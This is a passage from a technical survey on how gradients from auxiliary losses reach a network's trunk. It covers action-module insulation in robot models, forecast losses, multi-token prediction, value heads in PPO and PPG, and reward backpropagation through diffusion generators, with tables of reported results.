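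Another reason the cut can't be a complete remedy is that it keeps the action module from damaging the backbone's knowledge of language but doesn't make the module use that knowledge. Xu and colleagues also tested π0.5, a successor to π0 that they describe as insulated, on instructions that named a different object in a familiar scene. It succeeded in at most 1% of trials in each of four groups of tasks. Driess and colleagues likewise say their insulated model sometimes ignores instructions, and they suspect correlations in the training data are the cause.

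### A two-by-two test with a trained module

Choghari and colleagues trained a two-armed robot model on the FineART dataset. The model is useful here because its action module probably didn't start with random weights. They compared four versions, varying insulation and subtask training, which adds a loss for predicting the next step in words. All four kept the loss on action tokens, so that substitute training signal was always available. The progress score is the share of a task's stages that the robot completed.

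| Version | Progress | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask training and insulation | 72.6% | 28.0% |
| Insulation only | 67.1% | 26.0% |
| Subtask training only | 67.6% | 24.7% |
| Neither | 59.1% | 17.3% |

Insulation added 8.0 points of progress and 8.7 points of success without subtask training, but only 5.0 and 3.3 points with it. We would expect this if subtask labels partly replaced insulation by giving the backbone more practice with language.

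The number of trials limits what we can conclude from these results. A success rate p measured over n trials has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). Each version had 150 trials, 25 on each of six tasks, so the standard errors are 3.6 points for the version with only insulation and 3.1 for the version with neither. The difference between these two versions has a standard error of √(3.6² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.7 points. For the difference between the two versions with subtask training, the standard error is 5.1 points.

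| Estimate | Points of success | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of insulation with subtask training | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Effect of insulation without subtask training | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Average of the two effects | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Difference between the two effects | 5.3 | 6.9 |

These errors are calculated as if all the trials were alike, but some tasks were much harder than others. Calculating the error task by task gives a smaller error for the average effect, about 2.8 points. So insulation probably helped these trained models, but the evidence is borderline. The difference between the two effects could easily be noise, so the experiment doesn't show that subtask labels replace insulation. Choghari and colleagues also trained each version only once, and running more trials on the same models wouldn't correct for that.

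Part of the improvement also has little to do with choosing the right object. Without subtask training, insulation produced 13 more successes in 150 trials. Six of the 13 came from putting a cup on a shelf, which Choghari and colleagues describe as a simple, single-step task.

All four versions started from the public weights of π0.5. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) describes how that model's backbone was first trained on action tokens, then trained together with the action module. The public model can produce movements, and Choghari and colleagues describe no step that resets the action module, so the module was almost certainly already trained when their experiment began.

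If so, random initialization can't explain any benefit of insulation here. The module may still have made large errors at first because it had to adapt to a new robot and new tasks, and those errors could have disturbed the backbone similarly. Or the flow loss may favor visual shortcuts throughout training. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that insulation may be worth trying even with a trained module.

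In a separate test, the training data made a large difference even without insulation. Choghari and colleagues asked the robot to put a donut into the left, right or middle bin. Without subtask training, the model succeeded in 8 of 25 trials and put the donut in the wrong bin in the other 17. A robot that handled the donut perfectly but picked a bin at random would also be expected to succeed in about a third of trials. With subtask training, the robot succeeded in all 25 trials, even though gradients from the action module still reached the backbone.

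So changing the training data and losses was enough to fix a clear failure to follow instructions. Subtask training adds a language loss and gives the model instructions that change every few seconds and match the current movement more closely. Either change could explain the improvement. The second explanation would fit the view that models ignore instructions that give little information about what to do next.

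### Experiments that favor leaving the path open

Insulation is now common in robot models. In *LabVLA*, for example, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model for laboratory work on action tokens and then attached an action module behind a stop-gradient. But the largest controlled comparison so far found no general benefit from insulation.

Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, varied the stop-gradient and the action tokens separately. They trained a driving model and two robot-arm models, one a reimplementation of π0.5 and the other based on the open model MolmoAct2. For the driving model, they also varied the training order, either training the backbone and action module together from the start or starting one 100,000 steps before the other. Each version of the driving model took about 15,000 GPU hours.

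The driving scores measure average progress along a route across 827 simulated scenes. The robot scores measure average progress on three simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 trials of each.

| Model | Tokens, path cut | Tokens, path open | No tokens, path cut | No tokens, path open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, trained together | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Driving, backbone first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
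| Driving, module first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |
| π0.5 reimplementation | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

The open path did better in nine of the ten comparisons and practically tied in the other. The cut did the most harm without action tokens, when the backbone had no direct training in predicting actions. Driess and colleagues warned against using the cut without tokens, but did not test that version. The harm it did here shows how much the success of their recipe depends on the tokens.

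The two signals can also partly replace each other. When the driving model's parts trained together, the model scored 0.600 with tokens and the path cut, and 0.601 with the path open and no tokens. But the signals' effects didn't simply add up on the robot tasks, where adding tokens with the path open lowered MolmoAct2's score from 36.5% to 24.3%.

The effect of the cut also depended on the test. When the driving model only had to predict where a recorded driver went, the cut made little difference as long as the model had tokens. Without tokens, opening the gradient path reduced the average error by 26% on ordinary scenes and 24% on unusual ones. When the model actually drove, and so had to deal with the results of its own earlier errors, the open path helped even with tokens if the parts trained together. But models with tokens in which one part had a head start in training caused more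 collisions when the path was open.

These results are evidence against the idea that random initialization is the main problem. In the driving model trained together from the start, the module began with random weights, and opening the path improved progress by 0.103 with tokens and 0.176 without. When the module had already been trained, opening the path improved progress by only 0.028 and 0.066. If random weights made the open path harmful, we would expect opening it to help more after the module had been trained. The order of training also changed how many updates each part got, so these results don't refute the explanation.

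X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) also favors training without a stop-gradient. It describes a robot model that learns from action tokens, vision-language data and flow matching together. After early training, the flow loss supplied only about 5% of the backbone's update, and its gradient pointed in broadly the same direction as the action-token gradient. Isolating the gradients still made the robot's behavior substantially worse. A signal can therefore have a large effect even when it supplies little of the update, as with the pre-caching gradients in language models.

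### Why the results differ

Vision-language data could explain part of the disagreement. Hancock and colleagues included it in every version they trained jointly, and Driess and colleagues had already found that it restored instruction-following without the stop-gradient. If the data protects the backbone's knowledge, the stop-gradient adds little protection but still removes a useful signal about movement.

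Hancock and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. Their driving model explains its decisions in words, and they measured how often a separate model judged the explanations to match a reference. With tokens and both parts trained together, the match rate on ordinary scenes was 64.7% with the path cut and 64.9% with it open. Without tokens, the rates were 56.6% with the path cut and 63.5% with it open, so cutting the path did not help preserve this use of language.

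But producing a good explanation is different from following an instruction, and the robot scores measured progress on a task, not whether the robot chose the object it was told to. A model could score higher overall while ignoring more commands. Hancock and colleagues also trained each version only once and tested only in simulation, while Driess and colleagues tested mainly on real robots.

The amount of robot data may also matter. The π0.5 reimplementation learned mostly from DROID's 350 hours of recordings, whereas the original had more than 10,000 hours. With less data, a backbone may need every available signal about movement. Kadam and Parsa describe predicting future images as another such signal, which might reduce the need for gradients from the action module.

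A linear probe could help explain why a particular robot ignores an instruction. If the probe can't predict from the backbone's activations whether the command named the spoon or the trash, training has probably damaged the backbone's representation of the instruction, and insulation might prevent that. If it can, the activations still contain the information but the action module isn't using it, so better instructions in the training data would be a more promising remedy than a stop-gradient.

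## Future prediction as an auxiliary loss

Robot recordings can be used to train future prediction without extra labels, since each frame shows how the scene looked a moment after the previous one. Many developers add an auxiliary loss for predicting later frames, hoping the policy will learn more about how objects move. But the loss can also fall because the prediction head improves while the trunk learns nothing new.

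*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (Kim, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prediction target fixed and varies how its error reaches the part of the network that processes images. It does this first in a small transformer trained only to predict the future, then in complete robot policies.

### Two places to attach the prediction

The small transformer divides an image into an 8 × 8 grid of patches and processes one token per patch. For each patch, a head predicts how the patch's features will change over the next 24 frames. The target features come from a slowly updated copy of the image encoder, behind a stop-gradient. There are two versions:

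- **Vision tokens.** The head predicts each patch's future from that patch's own token.
- **Special tokens.** The model has 64 extra tokens that gather information from the patches through attention. The head predicts the future of patch i from special token i.

Each transformer layer adds its output to its input. If patch token i enters as vᵢ, it therefore leaves as vᵢ + Fᵢ, where Fᵢ is everything the layers added. Special token i starts as a learned vector qᵢ that doesn't depend on the image, and leaves as qᵢ + Aᵢ. Let ℓᵢ be the loss for patch i, and let uᵢ be its derivative with respect to the token the head reads. The gradient at patch token j is then:

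- vision tokens: ∂ℓᵢ/∂vⱼ = [i = j] uᵢ + (∂Fᵢ/∂vⱼ)ᵀ uᵢ
- special tokens: ∂ℓᵢ/∂vⱼ = (∂Aᵢ/∂vⱼ)ᵀ uᵢ

The bracket is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. The term containing it is the direct gradient at the same position, which carries the error for a patch to that patch's token regardless of what the attention layers do. Special tokens have no such term, so their gradient has to pass through attention, which can send it to any patch.

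Before training, Kim and colleagues divided the image into 16 regions and calculated how much of each region's forecast gradient landed in the same region. The share was 67% with vision tokens and 6.2% with special tokens, which is about the 1 in 16 expected by chance.

### Forecasts and representations

To score the forecasts, Kim and colleagues trained a decoder to turn features back into pixels. The score is

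G = (E_copy − E_forecast) / (E_copy − E_true),

where each E is the squared pixel error after decoding the current features, the forecast or the true future features. A forecast that nothing will change scores 0%, and one as good as the true features scores 100%. Vision tokens closed 45.0% of this gap over the full image and 56.4% on moving pixels, while special tokens closed 0.3% and 3.0%.

Linear probes showed a similar difference in the patch tokens. Kim and colleagues fit the probes on clips where the target object was near its usual position and tested them on clips where it was farther away. Probes predicting the robot's next 24 actions had an R² of 0.612 with vision tokens, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With special tokens, R² was −0.031, with a standard deviation of 0.401 over five seeds, so there was no reliable readout. Probing the special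 tokens themselves worked no better, so the information hadn't moved there. The encoder had trained on objects in both kinds of position, so this tests whether a readout transfers to positions new to the probe, not whether the encoder can handle them.

The size of the gap depends on the set-up. When Kim and colleagues used rotary position embeddings, which give each special token a fixed offset from its patch, special tokens forecast better than vision tokens (43.5% against 34.5%), but the probe still decoded actions less well with them (R² of 0.58 against 0.69). When the target also came from a frozen, pretrained image model, the two versions were nearly equal on both measures. So the near-total failure of special tokens in the first comparison doesn't hold in general, and a good forecast doesn't guarantee a better representation for control.

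### One forward pass, three backward passes

The two versions differ in the head's input as well as in where the gradient goes. Kim and colleagues therefore built a model in which they could change only the gradient. It uses special tokens with rotary positions, so that special token i attends mostly to patch i. The special tokens and patch tokens have separate transformer weights, so the patch tokens' weights can learn only from gradients that flow back through the special tokens' attention.

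The special tokens read a copy of the patch activations. The copy has the same values in every condition, but the backward pass differs:

- **Native:** the gradient returns to the patches it came from.
- **Blocked:** a stop-gradient keeps it from reaching any patch.
- **Shuffled:** the gradient goes to randomly chosen wrong patches, with a new random order for every example and training step.

The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds. It also includes a second set of models in which the two kinds of token share weights.

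| Weights | Gradient | Forecast gap closed | Position R² | Action R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Native | 50.8 ± 1.6% | 0.395 ± 0.060 | 0.249 ± 0.067 |
| Separate | Blocked | 42.9 ± 3.7% | 0.301 ± 0.027 | 0.342 ± 0.105 |
| Separate | Shuffled | 14.5 ± 15.1% | 0.067 ± 0.092 | 0.133 ± 0.206 |
| Shared | Native | 43.5 ± 0.4% | 0.534 ± 0.059 | 0.579 ± 0.158 |
| Shared | Blocked | 31.0 ± 3.1% | 0.436 ± 0.049 | 0.580 ± 0.077 |
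| Shared | Shuffled | 10.6 ± 11.2% | 0.164 ± 0.082 | 0.163 ± 0.116 |

With separate weights, the patch tokens do learn from the returned gradient, since forecasts and position decoding were both better with the native gradient than with the blocked one. Action decoding was lower with the native gradient, but that difference is within the noise.

The blocked model did well considering that its image layers never trained. Random layers still pass on a lot of information about the image, and the special tokens' own weights can learn to use it. The target also stays fixed in this model, because it comes from a copy of the same untrained layers.

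Blocking is a limited control because it removes the training signal altogether, so an improvement over it could come from training the image layers in almost any way. Shuffling keeps the signal but breaks the link between an error and its place in the image. Comparing native with shuffled gradients therefore tests whether the gradient's destination matters, and the results clearly show that it does.

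Shuffling has its own weakness, because a gradient applied to the wrong patch may not reduce the loss and can do damage. The shuffled model scored below even the untrained layers on every measure. For position, the native model's R² was 0.328 higher than the shuffled model's but only 0.094 higher than the blocked model's. Most of the 0.328 difference is therefore harm from the wrong gradient rather than benefit from the right one, which is why both controls are useful.

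None of these models matched the action decoding of vision tokens with the same position embeddings (0.690). Kim and colleagues attribute this to the direct same-position gradient, but the vision-token model also has a different forward pass. A second experiment is better evidence for their explanation because it changed only the backward pass of the original vision-token model. They averaged the gradient over each block of 2 × 2 patches and rescaled it to its original size. Position decoding fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, but action decoding fell from 0.61 to 0.26. Unlike shuffling, averaging leaves each error in roughly the right place, so action information in this model seems to depend on a gradient that distinguishes individual patches.

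### Shared weights as a substitute route

Sharing weights changed the action scores, which were now almost identical for the native and blocked models (0.579 and 0.580) and far higher than with separate weights. The stop-gradient still kept errors from reaching the patch activations, but the loss could now train the patch tokens' weights through the special tokens, much as in circuit sharing.

This version alone can't rule out that the forecast loss helps action decoding, because both models learned from that loss and the cut blocked only one path for its gradient. The cut did lower the forecast score and position decoding, so the shared weights didn't fully compensate for the blocked gradient.

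### Robustness in robot policies

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the robot model π0.5 with the action loss and a small forecast loss. They tested it on LIBERO and on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the instructions, object positions, object attributes, tasks or surroundings. The table gives success rates and standard deviations over three training seeds.

| Version | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO, objects moved | LIBERO-PRO, average |
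|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 92.3 ± 1.3% | 48.8 ± 5.9% | 59.5 ± 1.8% |
| 16 special tokens | 92.0 ± 1.7% | 45.9 ± 3.2% | 60.8 ± 1.5% |
| 256 special tokens | 90.7 ± 0.8% | 45.3 ± 3.3% | 60.2 ± 1.8% |
| 256 special tokens, fixed offsets | 92.6 ± 0.5% | 54.5 ± 2.4% | 63.5 ± 1.1% |
| Vision tokens | 94.7 ± 1.9% | 60.9 ± 1.0% | 66.3 ± 0.6% |
| Vision tokens, wrong futures | 92.2 ± 1.6% | 42.8 ± 6.3% | 59.2 ± 1.6% |

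The policy doesn't use the vision-token head's forecast, so the first row can stand in for a detached head, as with Dreamer's image decoder. The 12.1-point gain when objects moved must therefore come from the forecast gradient changing the trunk. Its standard error is about 3.5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. The 2.4-point gain on ordinary LIBERO is less certain.

In the last row, each image's target came from another image's future. The gradient still went mostly to the matching region, but the policy did no better than it did without forecasting. This rules out the possibility that just any extra loss on the vision tokens would have helped.

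The comparison with special tokens is less clean, because adding them changes the forward pass. Giving them fixed offsets from their patches raised success by 9.2 points when objects moved, which fits the idea that it matters where the gradient goes. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this mechanism in full policies is correlational.

The pattern was similar on a real robot, with one trained policy per version. With a blurred camera or unfamiliar pot positions, the success rate was 71% with vision tokens, 52% with 16 special tokens and 46% with no forecast. Each policy ran three trials on each of 21 layouts. The vision-token policy did better than the no-forecast policy on 11 layouts and worse on none. Its lead over the two versions with 256 special tokens was too small to be conclusive.

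Forecast gradients can also interact with other gradients. *MA-JEPA* (2026) trains teams of agents with two prediction losses, one for future internal states and one for outcomes such as reward. The average win rate was 77.0% when gradients from both losses reached each agent's own representation. It fell to 71.1% without the first gradient and 69.8% without the second, but only to 73.9% without either. The order of these three lower averages could be noise, since the tests used three seeds on three maps and results differed by map. If the order is real, removing one gradient at a time would overstate what the two contribute together.

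### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction (MTP) does something similar in language models. Extra heads predict tokens further ahead, so the loss at a position rewards information about later tokens directly, not only through pre-caching. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way.

Developers also have to choose where to attach these predictions. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) attaches them to added tokens that the ordinary tokens can't attend to, much like Kim and colleagues' special tokens.

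In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether MTP helps a model plan. In one task, two paths lead away from a start node, and the model must write out the one that reaches a given end node. Only the first step is difficult, because every later node has a single outgoing edge. Models trained on next-token prediction reached 50% accuracy, the same as guessing the first step. With one extra prediction head and 500,000 examples, models reached 100%.

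On 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token prediction to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. All the models generated one token at a time during testing, so the gains came from training.

### How the later-token loss trains an early layer

Huang and colleagues analyzed the path task in a two-layer attention model. Suppose that the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the end is 0 and the start is 3. The prompt lists the edges, then the end, then the start:

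3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3

The model should output 6 and then 0. It can find the 6 by working backward:

1. In layer 1, every position copies the token before it. The last position then holds the end node, 0, and the 0 in the edge list holds 6.
2. In layer 2, the last position finds the 0 in the edge list and outputs the 6 stored there.

In this model, the later-token head reads the output of layer 1 directly and has to predict the end node. At first, the last position attends equally to all ten tokens, with a weight of 0.1 on each. The probability the head gives to 0 is the total weight on tokens equal to 0, which is f = 0.2. The derivative of the loss, −log f, with respect to the attention score of token j is

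0.1 − 0.1/f = −0.4 if token j is 0, and 0.1 otherwise.

Gradient descent therefore raises the scores of both zeros. The end node's place in the edge list varies between graphs, but the node also always appears just before the last position. Averaged over random edge orders, the derivative is −0.4 for the previous token and −0.025 for each of the four places in the edge list where the end node can appear, so the model mainly learns to attend to the previous token. Attention in layer 1 depends only on the distance between tokens, so the model then also attends to the previous token within the edge list, where it needs to do so.

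With next-token prediction alone, the gradient reaches layer 1 only through layer 2, which initially attends to every token equally. The correct answer, 6, is never the token just before the last position. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent then lowers attention to the previous token, moving the model away from the solution. The two-layer model can represent the solution under either loss, so the failure comes from training.

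Much of the separation between layers comes from the proof's setup, in which the later-token head reads only layer 1 and layer 1 finishes training before layer 2 starts. In the usual design, every head sits on top of the whole trunk, so the later-token gradient passes through all the layers. Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer model, which suggests that it learned a similar procedure. To show that it learned the procedure in the same way, they would need to block the later-token gradient at chosen layers and retrain.

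### Detached and joint heads

MTP heads can also draft several tokens for the main model to check in one pass, and a detached head can be enough for this. *GrowMTP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attached a randomly initialized head to the language model Qwen3-4B and trained it during reinforcement learning, without letting its gradient into the trunk. The number of tokens produced per checking pass rose from 1.00, the minimum, to 2.91. The trunk evidently held enough information for useful drafts without learning from the head's errors.

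Training the trunk along with the head can make the head more accurate. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) reports that second-token predictions consistently improved when the trunk was trained too instead of frozen. That comparison measures only the head's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the trunk became better at anything else.

Teoh's experiments measure both, in models trained from scratch with up to 1.2 billion parameters. An ordinary next-token model can again stand in for one with a detached head. Teoh also tested a partial cut. Let x be 1 for the correct token, p the probability from the MTP head, and q the probability the ordinary head gives the same token once it has seen the text in between. The MTP head's error splits exactly:

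p − x = (p − q) + (q − x).

If p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, the total error of −0.5 consists of a −0.2 difference from the ordinary head and a −0.3 error that the ordinary head would also have made. The second part, the residual, supplied about 80% of the MTP gradient reaching the trunk and was much noisier than the first. Small test steps along the residual worsened next-token prediction, whereas steps along the first part improved it.

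Teoh's method, Soft-MTP, removes the residual from the gradient to the MTP heads and the trunk. It adds sg(h) − h to the ordinary head's input, where h is the MTP head's hidden state. This term is zero in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it sends the MTP head a gradient that cancels the residual. The table shows results for the largest models.

| Training | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average accuracy on general tests | HumanEval, 64 attempts | MATH-500 |
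|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | 10.57 | 56.8% | 39.0% | 24.8% |
| Ordinary MTP | 10.89 | 56.8% | 40.9% | 23.2% |
| Soft-MTP | 10.74 | 57.3% | 43.9% | 25.0% |

Before testing on HumanEval (code) and MATH-500 (math), Teoh discarded the extra heads and fine-tuned each model on next-token prediction, so any benefit had to come from the rest of the model. Ordinary MTP improved the HumanEval score but not the MATH-500 score, and it made next-token prediction worse. Removing the residual reversed about half of the increase in perplexity and improved the other three scores. So at this size, the later-token loss changes what the model learns, but much of its gradient is unhelpful.

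The gradient can do more harm during reinforcement learning. *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compared a detached head with joint training in the 7-billion-parameter model MiMo-7B-RL. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 58.9% with the head detached and 47.7% when the head's ordinary prediction loss also trained the trunk. In the larger model GLM-4.5-Air, the figures were 65.9% and 54.8%.

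Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch between the two losses. Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely, but the prediction loss trains the model to imitate both. For a step size η, they estimate the MTP gradient's effect on expected reward as

ηλ(1 − Lη) g_RL·g_MTP − ½Lη²λ²‖g_MTP‖²,

where λ is the weight on the MTP loss and L limits how quickly the reward's gradient can change. The first term is positive only if the two gradients broadly agree. The second is a cost that remains even when they are unrelated. In their measurements, the agreement stayed near zero for the prediction loss, leaving mostly the cost.

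Giving the MTP head the same reward-based objective as the main model helped at first, but the gradients agreed less as training went on. On the AIME 2024 math contest, this version scored 48.9% after 30 steps, compared with 48.3% for the detached version, but by the end it had fallen to 38.9%, compared with 45.3%. Wang and colleagues then adjusted λ throughout training according to how well the gradients agreed. This raised MiMo's average to 61.7%, 2.8 points above the detached version, though more than half of the gain came from one benchmark, AIME 2025.

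## Value and reward gradients inside the policy network

Detaching a multi-token prediction head can protect a language model from an unhelpful loss during reinforcement learning. The reward is harder to study this way because it usually has no gradient path into the model to cut.

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the network that chooses actions or, in a language model, writes text. A reward model, usually a second network fit to human preferences, scores the result. Suppose a policy answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and w = 0, so p = 0.5. If it answers "yes" and the reward model gives a score of 0.8, the standard update to w is proportional to 0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.4. This formula uses the score as a number and contains no derivative of the reward model, so the update is still 0.4 with a stop-gradient around the score. A stop-gradient ablation would therefore show no effect,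 even though the score determines what the policy learns.

Three arrangements do create a path:

| Arrangement | Gradient path | Where to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and value heads share a trunk | Value loss → value head → trunk | Between the value head and the trunk |
| The reward is differentiable and trains the policy directly | Reward → output → generation steps → policy weights | Before a chosen generation step |
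| One network both generates and judges | Judging loss → judging head → backbone | Between the judging head and the backbone |

### A value head on the policy's trunk

Many agents have a policy head that chooses actions and a value head that estimates how much reward will follow. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains the policy to maximize the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â).

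Here ρ is an action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. The advantage, Â, is how much better the action turned out than the value head predicted. Clipping removes the incentive to push the probability further once ρ is more than ε from 1. The value head minimizes ½(V − V_target)², where V is its estimate and V_target comes from the rewards the agent later collected.

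The value head affects the policy in two ways. Its loss sends a gradient into the shared trunk, and its estimates are used as constants to compute the advantage in the policy loss. If an action earns 10 and the value head expected 7, the advantage is 3 and the policy learns to take the action more often. If it expected 12, the advantage is −2 and the policy learns to take the action less often. A stop-gradient between the value head and the trunk blocks the gradient, but the policy loss still uses the value estimates. Those estimates may be worse when the value head is detached, so a drop in performance could come from poorer features in the trunk or from poorer advantages.

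Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, wanted to keep the features that the value loss produces without letting that loss interfere with the policy. Their method, PPG, alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the policy network trains with PPO while a separate network learns the values. In the auxiliary phase, an extra value head on the policy network trains the policy's trunk with the loss

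½(V − V_target)² + β · KL(old policy ‖ current policy).

The KL term penalizes changes in the action probabilities, so the value loss can reshape the features while mostly preserving the agent's behavior.

On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, PPG needed less experience to learn than well-tuned PPO in nearly every game. Cobbe and colleagues also tested a single-network version, which detached the value head during the policy phase and let the value gradient into the trunk during the auxiliary phase. It did almost as well as the two-network version. They had worried that the detached head would learn poorly, but this wasn't a major problem, probably because the full value gradient reached the trunk again in every auxiliary phase.

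So the value loss doesn't have to train the trunk at the same time as the policy loss. The experiment doesn't show whether the policy needs features from the value loss, because the value gradient still reaches the trunk later. Cobbe and colleagues report that sharing parameters is critical in Procgen, which suggests the policy needs those features. But giving each head its own network changes more than one gradient path, as the action-correction experiment by Chen and colleagues showed.

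PPG's lead over PPO may also have other causes, such as training the value function for longer on the same data. Performance kept improving up to about six passes in the auxiliary phase, whereas one pass was close to optimal for the policy. To find out what the trunk learns from the value gradient, an experimenter would have to detach the value head throughout training and check that its estimates stayed accurate.

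Policies can also lose their features when no value gradient reaches them. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) trained PPO agents with separate policy and value networks in its main experiments. It measured feature rank, the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in a network's last hidden layer. The policy's rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight set-ups with simulated bodies. In some cases it collapsed along with performance. All the neurons in the layer became inactive, and the policy gave the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. In Phoenix, the value network's rank was still high when the policy collapsed.

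The value network's rank depended more on how often rewards arrived. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, it collapsed before the policy's did. If the two networks shared a trunk, the value gradient might help preserve varied features when rewards are frequent but make them disappear faster when rewards are rare. Cutting the gradient could then help or hurt just by changing the stability of training, so a difference in score wouldn't show that the value loss had taught a particular behavior.

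### Training an image generator through its reward

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and applying the same network many times, removing some noise at each step. If a neural network then scores the image, every operation between the generator's weights and the score is differentiable. Developers can therefore train the generator on the gradient of the score, which indicates how each pixel should change.

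In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 steps per image. Their method, DRaFT-K, puts a stop-gradient on the partly finished image K steps before the end, so the reward gradient passes back through only the last K steps. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran a similar ablation on version 1.5 in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*.

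Both groups froze the original weights and trained a small set of added weights, called LoRA weights. For the results below, both used Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model fit to people's choices between images. Prabhudesai and colleagues appear to multiply the score by ten.

| Steps that carry the gradient | HPSv2, Clark and colleagues | HPSv2 × 10, Prabhudesai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
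| Original model | 0.2695 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 0.3467 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 0.3500 | – |
| 10 | 0.3431 | 3.14 |
| 30 | 0.3116 | – |
| 50 | 0.3033 | Collapsed |
| Random number up to 50 | – | 3.30 |

Clark and colleagues got the best results with short gradient paths. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that using the full path made the model produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Their method, AlignProp, therefore picks the path length K at random, which worked better than fixing K at 1 or 10.

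The two studies show conflicting trends between K = 1 and K = 10. Their results at K = 1 (0.347 and about 0.291) are further apart than those of the models that didn't collapse within either study. Other training settings therefore seem to matter at least as much as K, and neither table is a reliable guide to the best K.

A generator that produces a single number shows why a long path can cause trouble. Let each step add 0.2x + θ to the current value x, with the same weight θ at every step. Counting only the last K steps, the derivative of the final value with respect to θ is

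1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2ᴷ⁻¹.

This is 1 for K = 1, about 26 for K = 10 and about 45,500 for K = 50.

Clark and colleagues found that their gradients also exploded as K grew. Capping the gradient at a very small size considerably improved results with the full path, but they were still worse than with the short paths, so size is probably not the whole explanation. The gradient's direction also changed, and beyond K = 30 it was almost at right angles to the gradient for K = 1.

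### What the steps before the cut learn

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes the steps before the stop-gradient as having zero reward guidance. Those steps still change because they share weights with the steps after it, much like circuit sharing in language models.

Clark and colleagues checked this by training with K = 1 and then using the new LoRA weights for only part of generation. The images changed substantially only if the new weights ran for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, so training through a single step had changed the network's behavior across many steps.

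Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their trained LoRA weights for ten denoising steps at a time. The early steps mainly affected an image's content and the late ones its fine detail. The researchers suggest that backpropagating through only a few steps may prevent a model from adapting the content. Changing K, the number of steps backpropagated through, can't settle this, because the steps share weights and gradients computed at late steps can also change the early ones. A better test would give early and late steps separate LoRA weights, as in the untied training of language models, and cut the gradient between them.

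### Shorter paths and reward hacking

A short gradient path doesn't prevent reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measured reward without doing the intended task. When Clark and colleagues trained on an aesthetic quality score, the images improved at first and then became nearly identical. Randomly disabling 95% of the aesthetic model's units during training didn't prevent this. A one-step variant trained on HPSv2 also overfit to its reward. The best remedy they found was scaling down the LoRA weights after training.

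Scores from a second reward model give a rough idea of how specific the gains are. Training through one step on PickScore, another model of human preferences, raised HPSv2 by 0.018, while training on HPSv2 itself raised it by 0.077. Neither study made this comparison across different values of K, so we can't tell from the ablations whether shorter paths cause more or less hacking. The low HPSv2 score at K = 50 could mean that the model exploited the reward less, or just that it trained badly.

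*LeapAlign* (2026) limits reward hacking by changing the loss to max(0, λ − r), where r is the reward, so the gradient is zero once an image's reward passes λ. This helps only if images reach λ. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used this loss with λ = 0.55, but the average reward of its trained models was at most 0.44 on test prompts, so the limit probably applied to few images.

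Wang, Niu and colleagues also changed which steps carry the gradient. They worked with flow matching, the method that many robot models use to generate movements. Their FlowBP-Sparse method first generates an image without computing gradients, then recomputes a few randomly chosen steps with gradients on. If v is the network's output, x the partly finished image and h the step size, each chosen step is

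xᵢ₋₁ = xᵢ − hᵢ · v(sg(xᵢ)).

The stop-gradient applies to the network's input, so the gradient can still pass back along the first xᵢ without being multiplied through the network. With the same change, every chosen step in the one-number generator adds exactly 1 to the derivative, so fifty steps give a derivative of 50 instead of 45,500.

A second version, FlowBP-Bridge, partly restores one connection between steps by setting the network's input at that point to α · x + (1 − α) · sg(x). The input still equals x, but only a fraction α of the gradient passes through. On the image generator FLUX.1-dev, the training reward was highest with an intermediate α and a moderate number of steps carrying gradients.

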